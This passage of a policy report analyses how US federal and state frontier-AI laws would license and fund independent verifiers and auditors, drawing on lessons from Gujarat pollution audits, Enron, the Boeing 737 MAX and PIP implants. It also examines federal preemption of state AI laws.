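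By January 2026, SB 813 called for a state commission instead. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, the non-profit that also backs the FRONTIER Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no group of seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care and cybersecurity.

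Legislators dropped both the commission and the protection from lawsuits. The act, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant but not conclusive. McNerney called the result a "voluntary flexible framework" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

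Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates auditors, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or negotiating for a job with the client during the audit, and requires them to list anything they were unable to examine. An earlier version barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final act lets them start job talks as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants satisfy the act's independence rules by following those of their own profession.

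None of this requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. A draft of SB 53 required one every year, but legislators removed the requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that, of the three states with a frontier law, only Illinois kept it. The Illinois Senate passed its bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

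Once the Illinois duty is in force, a company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer will have 90 days before the duty applies to it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the auditor checks compliance with the whole act and recommends improvements where appropriate. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other apart from the auditor's fee, which may not depend on the result.

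| | Question for the verifier | Compulsory? | Government approval of the verifier | Must be independent of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | does the developer comply with the act? | yes, from 2028 | none reported | the developer |
| California IVO | how risky is the system? | no | designation | the assessed company |
| FRONTIER Act audit | does the developer follow its framework? | yes | none | the developer |
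| FRONTIER Act IVO | are the safeguards adequate? | yes, for very large developers | licence | the AI industry |

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Under the U.S. House bill, a firm applying to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the firm's tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Firms could therefore compete on method. But a firm could lose its licence for departing from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work, so a cautious applicant would promise only what it was sure it could do.

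The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation in the models the firm assesses. No applicant could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend safeguards but cannot make a developer adopt them. The regulations will probably have to treat the requirement as a test of whether the firm can find problems.

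The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, a stricter requirement than California's. It would report its funding sources and audit its own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. Yet an IVO's fees would come from AI companies, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for them. A strict definition of independence would leave few candidates, but staff could judge a company one year and join it the next if the definition were loose. The bill forbids tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result, but leaves the equivalent rule for IVOs to the regulations.

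The developer could limit the IVO's access to records, staff and systems through security rules, if those rules were reasonable and narrowly tailored. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so a developer that obstructed the IVO would risk a public record of the obstruction as well as a fine. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a finished report, though it might still see drafts.

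A verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of determining that one exists. The deadline prevents the verifier from withholding its conclusion while the client negotiates. But it also gives a nervous verifier a reason to delay making the determination.

The bill's treatment of lawsuits adds to that caution, because it protects an IVO that misses a catastrophe more clearly than one that raises a false alarm. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity covers only losses connected with a catastrophic risk that materialises, so it would not obviously apply if a developer sued over a false alarm that led the Secretary to suspend its model for weeks. The IVO's duty to refer would still be a good defence.

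There is a case for giving verifiers some immunity, because few insurers would cover a small firm against a billion-dollar claim. Without immunity, there might be no applicants. But it also makes loss of the licence the main penalty for careless work.

An IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the safeguards were inadequate because the developer failed to act. A late warning would also count, so an IVO that discovers its own mistake has a reason to disclose it. It also has a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice, although a vague warning without an adequate correction would not protect its licence.

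Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) recommended a similar rule in *Both Eyes Open*, which modelled a market of private AI regulators. They found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies could backfire, because companies would adjust to how hard the regulators looked. They suggested that governments reward regulators routinely and withhold the reward from any regulator that missed a danger it should have found.

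The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from leniency only if officials are likely to discover what it missed. A hypothetical IVO has two clients, each worth $5 million a year in profit. If a harsh report adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing one client, its expected cost is $1 million a year. A lenient report puts the licence at risk, and with it the full $10 million a year. Leniency is therefore more profitable if it carries less than a 10% chance of losing the licence.

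Disasters are too rare to provide that chance, so it would have to come from officials checking the verifiers' work. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. But the bill does not require these checks, fund them, or specify that a different IVO must do them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to a similar system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat, India, required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Auditors needed government certification, and the rules limited how many plants they could audit and how many years in a row they could audit the same one. The factory still chose the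 auditor and negotiated the fee.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
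- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about a fifth of them, soon after each visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from selecting better auditors.

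Emissions at plants in the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mostly because the worst polluters made cuts. The regulator tended to save its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them at once. It does show that certification and limits on repeat business had not been enough while the factory controlled the auditor's income. The FRONTIER Act has changed less of that relationship than the trial did:

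| | Old system in Gujarat | Tested system | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | the factory | random assignment | the developer |
| Source of the fee | the factory | central pool | the developer |
| Repeat checks | rare | random, about 20% of readings | possible but not required |
| Reward for accuracy | none | extra pay in the second year | none, though serious failure can cost the licence |

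The design would need some adjustment for AI. An engineer can check a smokestack reading by measuring again, but two IVOs might disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently. Repeat checks would therefore work best on the factual parts of an assessment, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack. Random assignment would also help less with three licensed IVOs than with dozens of auditors, but it would still stop a developer from dropping an IVO that had criticised it.

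A central pool is easier to copy. The Under Secretary could charge very large developers a fee, pay the IVOs from it and assign them to companies. Congress would have to change the text, which directs the developer to "retain" an IVO and allows fees only to cover the cost of registration. Anthropic, itself a developer, suggested government or pooled funding in its June 2026 policy framework, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer.

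### Company accounts, aircraft and breast implants

American companies still pay their own auditors, but Congress restricted the relationship after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in one year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and made lead partners rotate off a client after five years. Certain members of an audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job with the client, under a rule much like the one California dropped from AB 1405.

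The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and is funded by fees on public companies and brokers. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. But inspection has not eliminated poor audits. In 2023, inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion in at least one area. The board looks for riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

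KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the oversight board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board would inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that rechecked IVOs' work would have to keep secret from both IVOs and developers which work it would recheck.

In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and delegated much of the work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, who acted on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its final report on the aircraft (2020), the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding staff with delegated duties reported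 possible undue pressure.

An IVO would be a separate company, so its staff would not fear for their jobs in the same way. The FAA's own weakness is more relevant. Officials who relied on delegated work did not fully understand how the software had changed, and an Under Secretary without technical staff could likewise receive an IVO's report on time and not understand it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

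Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier paid by PIP, repeatedly approved the company's quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French officials found the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

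In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though it had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. EU regulations now require unannounced visits and tests of samples. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO ask for access but does not require surprise checks. A developer that knew the date of a test could present a model with stronger safeguards than the one customers use, unless the verifier also sampled the version in use.

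### Who could do the work

There are few candidates to serve as verifiers. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called today's AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, professional rules and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee concluded that the missing framework, rather than a lack of interest, had held back audit requirements in California.

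The non-profit METR and a few specialist companies know how to test frontier models, but they are small. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free use of their models. To become an IVO under the bill, it would have to change that policy or find pooled funding.

The large accounting firms have audit staff and experience but would need to hire technical experts. They also do business with the companies they would audit. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 employees. Under the FRONTIER Act, such deals might disqualify a firm from auditing the developer involved, and they could make it hard for the firm to prove its independence from the whole industry. The bill would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so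 an accounting firm could work with a group of model testers. The same conflict rules would apply to both.

Demand would also be limited. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet the bill's tests for a very large developer, so one client might provide half of an IVO's income. That makes letting developers choose their verifier a bigger problem than letting companies choose their auditor, since a big audit firm can lose a client with little effect on its income. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

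Europe's experience with medical devices shows that stricter rules for certifiers can cause delays. After the PIP scandal, the EU made its certifiers requalify under stricter rules, and too few did so in time to handle the work. In 2023 it postponed the deadlines for many devices by several years. The FRONTIER Act avoids such a backlog by not requiring adequacy reviews until there is a licensed IVO, but this could leave the largest developers without a review for years.

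Evaluators of frontier models have so far worked largely on the developers' terms. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days for work that had once taken months. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR more information, including the model's written reasoning and answers to questions about its training. But METR disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public account.

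*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who can only send questions to a model may miss faults that they could find by examining its internal workings or training records. An IVO would have a legal right to much of that material and could report to the government without the client's approval.

Accountants distinguish levels of assurance, meaning how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for AI. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which auditors take some of the company's claims on trust. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and rely less on its honesty. At the fourth, they verify continuously and could detect deliberate deception. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for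 frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes the top levels as not yet achievable.

The FRONTIER Act requires auditors and IVOs to describe their methods but does not require them to state a level of assurance, so a reader could mistake three weeks of interviews for a deep technical investigation. The regulations could fix this by requiring each report to state its level, which would also make reports on different companies easier to compare.

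### Trade secrets and cost

Companies worry that a verifier who sees their training methods could leak them, or carry ideas to a rival that is also a client. In their letter, the trade groups asked for auditors with a binding duty of confidentiality. The bill partly meets this request. It lets developers impose security rules and redact what they publish, and it exempts IVO assessments from public-records requests. Company auditors have handled secrets on similar terms for decades.

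Stolen weights would be a more serious loss than a leaked method. California's SB 813 directs officials to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, but the FRONTIER Act's grounds for revocation omit them. The regulations could add them, and could also require verifiers to examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as compliance auditors may already have to.

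Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to hide criticism. Anthropic's framework would sensibly bar evaluators from disclosing confidential details, such as a model's architecture, but otherwise leave them largely free to publish their findings, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the report and makes the redactions, although officials can ask the Under Secretary to review any that seem too broad.

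Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A developer in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If continuous assessment cost $30 million a year, an invented but generous figure, that would be less than 1% of the developer's AI spending. Delays and senior engineers' time may cost it more than the verifier's fee.

Governments face costs as well. California officials estimated that an earlier version of the AB 1405 registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's entire appropriation for fiscal 2026. A registry mostly records who the auditors are, and testing whether their judgements are right would need more expensive staff.

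The trade group TechNet also fears duplication, since Ohio and Connecticut have considered their own versions of private verification. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would spare developers a second audit in Illinois, because it bars states from imposing their own auditing duties for catastrophic risk. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois act among the laws this clause targets. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand, so a developer might have to undergo both audits, though one auditor could probably do much of the work for both in a single visit.

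## Whether federal law should override state law

Most developers would prefer one audit to two. Since 2025, technology companies and the Trump administration have tried several ways to stop states from writing their own AI rules, but none has displaced a state frontier AI law so far. A federal statute could override these laws by setting a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, but the latest proposal would set a floor, which allows them.

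### The attempts since 2025

The first attempt to override state AI laws was the broadest. The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main tax and spending bill of 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It set no federal rules to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

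In November President Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise took up the idea, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

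Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Secretary to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, according to Farmer (2026) in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, but their laws would stay in force unless a court blocked them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said "an executive order can't block states", according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

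The task force plans to argue, among other things, that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to Congress to regulate. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win by rejecting a challenge to a California law that in practice governs how farmers in other states raise pigs.

The threat of a lawsuit can still influence state law. Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no such authority, according to Broadband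 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework published on 20 March 2026. The Great American AI Act draft, which followed in June, would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers fewer subjects but has no end date. In her outline of 19 November, Trahan proposed making that section a minimum standard that states could exceed.

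### The White House and Utah's HB 286

The administration also lobbied against a bill in Utah, a state its own party controls. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in the state House. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's law and put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Developers of chatbots with a million monthly users would have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use the chatbots.

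On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, had said in December that the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety. But the letter opposed the whole bill, including its child protection plan. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

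Fiefia has since won a seat in that chamber, after beating a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back. He accepts that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter, but wants states to keep control of issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that the harms are national, and the law of the state where a developer is headquartered is a poor way to protect people elsewhere. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Representative Houchin, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with them, cited the OpenAI breakout.

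State rules also affect people in other states. A developer usually sells the same model nationwide, so it will tend to follow the strictest rule everywhere. If California required a costly test, customers in Ohio would share the cost without having voted for any of the legislators responsible.

The federal government also has more capacity to regulate AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complex regulations, while Illinois has nothing comparable for running a technical audit programme. He thinks California cannot realistically make xAI publish more than the brief, general framework it adopted to comply with SB 53. However, this is mainly an argument for passing a federal law rather than for overriding state law, since federal officials could set detailed standards and still let a state go further.

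Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, worries that states will define AI products differently. His example was laws that require a website to check users' ages but restrict the personal data it can use to do so. The costs would fall hardest on small companies, some of which might withdraw from difficult states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

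Section 9(b) would do little about these complaints. It preserves state laws on minors, including age checks. The state frontier laws mostly apply to large companies and use nearly the same definitions. Companies of that size can manage the differences, such as those in reporting deadlines. Schruers's argument applies better to a broad law on AI products than to a narrow one on catastrophic risk.

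### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster without state laws and become more productive. If adoption did not speed up, the estimate would fall to about $39 billion.

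Federal taxes raise roughly 17% of the country's economic output, so $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion in extra output. Over ten years, that averages $330 billion a year, or about 1% of the American economy today. The estimate therefore depends on state AI laws holding back the whole economy by about that much.

State laws might slow AI adoption if states passed many strict ones on hiring, lending and health care, where businesses use AI every day. One analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But a law that makes OpenAI publish a safety framework is unlikely to stop a dentist from buying scheduling software. Some rules may speed up adoption by giving buyers more confidence in a product.

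The estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act by eight months and covers state AI laws in general. Section 9(b) would leave most of those laws in place, so the $600 billion does not estimate what that section would save. The figure is for federal revenue, so it also excludes any harm that state laws prevent.

### The case for the states

By 4 December 2026, three states had enacted frontier laws but Congress had not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act supports his point, since its sponsors took many of its duties from the state laws. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress would have had no such law in operation to learn from.

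States can also correct a mistake sooner. Fiefia said of the June draft's freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". California enacted SB 53 less than two years after Britain opened the first AI safety institute, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. States can move too fast, as New York did, and it had to replace its first version of the RAISE Act. But that error affected only one state's law, and the legislature fixed it before the law took effect.

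Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft. They warned that the technology industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court to strike down state measures. Bullock's analysis supports their concern. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody could predict how courts would read it. He thought that replacing the states' catastrophic-risk laws with stronger federal ones would be a reasonable compromise, but doubted that a court would apply the draft only to those laws.

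Hendrix reports that the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, criticized the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the presidents of unions representing teachers and flight attendants called it a "giveaway to the AI industry", and that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". His group found the July bill better but still objected to its preemption clause.

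EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggests that Congress adopt the strongest protections any state has and let courts resolve direct conflicts. When a company cannot obey both a federal law and a state law, the federal law already prevails, even if it has no clause overriding state law. If the federal rules were strong enough, states would have less reason to add their own.

### What section 9(b) would void

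Section 9(b) of the U.S. House text bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, related outside auditing or verification, or incident reporting. Other clauses preserve laws that do not target AI developers, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules on their own use of AI.

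The table applies the June draft, section 9(b) and Trahan's proposed floor to six examples. The last column is less certain because Trahan has not published the bill's text.

| State measure | June draft | Section 9(b) | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish a framework | probably suspended | disputed | stands where it is stricter |
| a future law requiring audits every three months | suspended | void | stands |
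| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | suspended | mostly stands | probably stands |
| a ban on releasing models that fail a bioweapons test | suspended | probably stands | probably stands |
| chatbot rules for minors | mostly stand | stand | stand |
| a public nuisance suit over an AI attack | stands | stands | stands |

The word "new" puts SB 53 in doubt. If it means "new since the federal act became law", California could keep enforcing SB 53 but could not add to it. If it means "beyond what federal law requires", most of SB 53's publication and reporting duties would be at risk. The sponsors intend the broader result, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois acts. But courts interpret a preemption clause mainly by its text, and this clause does not name those acts.

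The wording is awkward to apply to the Illinois audit requirement, which the state enacted in 2026 but which does not bind developers until January 2028. If the FRONTIER Act became law in July 2027, a developer could argue that the requirement was new because it had not taken effect, while Illinois could argue that it was a year old, counting from enactment. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by naming the state acts it wants to displace.

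The clause would block light state rules more clearly than some stronger ones. A state could not require a developer to publish its bioweapons test results or make outside certification a condition of release. It might be able to ban the release of a model that made bioweapons easier to build, because a ban is not disclosure, auditing or reporting, but a developer could argue that the ban interfered with the federal scheme.

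SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive for the same reason. If Fiefia brought HB 286 back and Utah enacted it, its whistleblower clause and child protection plan requirement would probably survive, but its requirements for safety plans and incident reports would not. California's current suit against OpenAI relies on general laws, which section 9 preserves, though any part that relied on SB 53 could fail.

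The ban on state incident reporting covers more companies than the federal duty that would replace it. Section 9 defines a developer as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but only frontier developers would have to report incidents to the Commerce Department. If someone stole a small biological model trained with 10^24 operations, the developer would not have to report the theft to the department, and a state could not pass a law requiring a report.

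The ban on state duties would also take effect before federal frameworks and audits were due. The bill sets no later start date for section 9, so if it became law on 1 July 2027, the ban would apply that day and the federal requirements would follow a year later. On the broader reading of "new", developers could go that year without having to keep a framework under any American law. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, a change that could be made by adding one sentence to the bill.

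### The ceiling for medical devices

Since 1976, Congress has barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. That wording is clearer than "new substantive obligations".

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. He and his wife sued under New York law, arguing among other things that the design was unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that a 1976 federal law on medical devices blocked the claims, because a jury that found the company liable would in effect be requiring a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if a company broke the federal requirements.

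The ruling depended on how closely the FDA had examined the device. A full review took about 1,200 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed similar claims over a pacemaker part that the agency had cleared by a quicker route. That route took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether a product was similar to one already on sale.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no official would approve a model before its release, so developers would get protection from state rules without the review that justified that protection for Medtronic. Supporters can answer that the state rules at issue don't require approval either, and that Congress would replace them with stronger duties of the same kind. Section 9 also leaves victims more recourse than the device law does, because it preserves ordinary lawsuits.

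The device law lets a state ask the FDA to exempt a stricter requirement from preemption, but section 9 has no similar process. Congress could add one by letting states apply to the Under Secretary, for example to require more frequent audits after a serious incident.

### The floors in health and financial privacy

The federal health privacy rules issued under HIPAA, a 1996 law, set a minimum standard. They override a state rule only if it is "contrary" to them, meaning that a hospital could not obey both or that the state rule would obstruct the federal one. Even a contrary state rule stands if it is "more stringent", for example because it restricts the sharing of records more tightly or gives patients more access to their own.

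No official has to approve a state rule as more stringent. The health department considered giving advisory opinions on the question but dropped the idea from its final regulations in 2000. Hospitals and their lawyers judge first, and courts settle disputes. Florida cited nursing homes for refusing to give dead residents' records to their spouses, and the homes sued. They risked breaking one law by obeying the other until 2013, when a federal appeals court ruled that the federal rules overrode the state law because it protected privacy less.

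Congress chose differently for financial privacy. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a state law may give bank customers more protection than the federal one, and a federal agency decides whether it does. The FTC made these decisions until 2011, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over. Anyone affected can ask for a decision. In 2001 the FTC told North Dakota that its stricter law on sharing customers' data could stand, because a bank could comply with both laws.

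A second federal statute can override state laws that a floor leaves in place. In 2003 California gave bank customers more control over data sharing among companies under common ownership, as the 1999 act allowed. Banks sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets a ceiling on state rules about such sharing, and the courts took until 2008 to settle which part of California's rule survived. A floor in the FRONTIER Act would likewise not protect state laws from a ceiling in another AI bill passed by Congress.

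### Who would decide under Trahan's floor

A state law requiring audits every three months would be an easy case under a federal floor, because it is plainly stricter than the federal rule and a developer could obey both. A state law requiring developers to publish unredacted audit reports would be harder to judge, because the reports would inform readers but also help anyone looking for a weakness to attack. A developer would therefore dispute the state's claim that the law was more protective than the federal rule, and argue that it was less protective.

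Trahan has not published a text that settles who would rule on such a case. If the Under Secretary did, much as an agency does under financial privacy law, companies could get a ruling before spending money on compliance. But the Under Secretary would report to the Commerce Secretary, whom Trump told in 2025 to list "onerous" state laws. Courts would be less exposed to political pressure but could take years to rule.

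Congress could leave less to interpretation by defining in the act what makes a state law stricter, such as a shorter reporting deadline, more frequent audits or a lower revenue threshold. It would still need a separate rule for state laws that are stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

Under a federal floor, states could reduce duplicate paperwork themselves, because each state act already lets the state accept an equally strict federal standard for incident reports. Companies would still have to persuade each state to accept it, and a future legislature could reverse that decision. CCIA wants a law that removes that risk.
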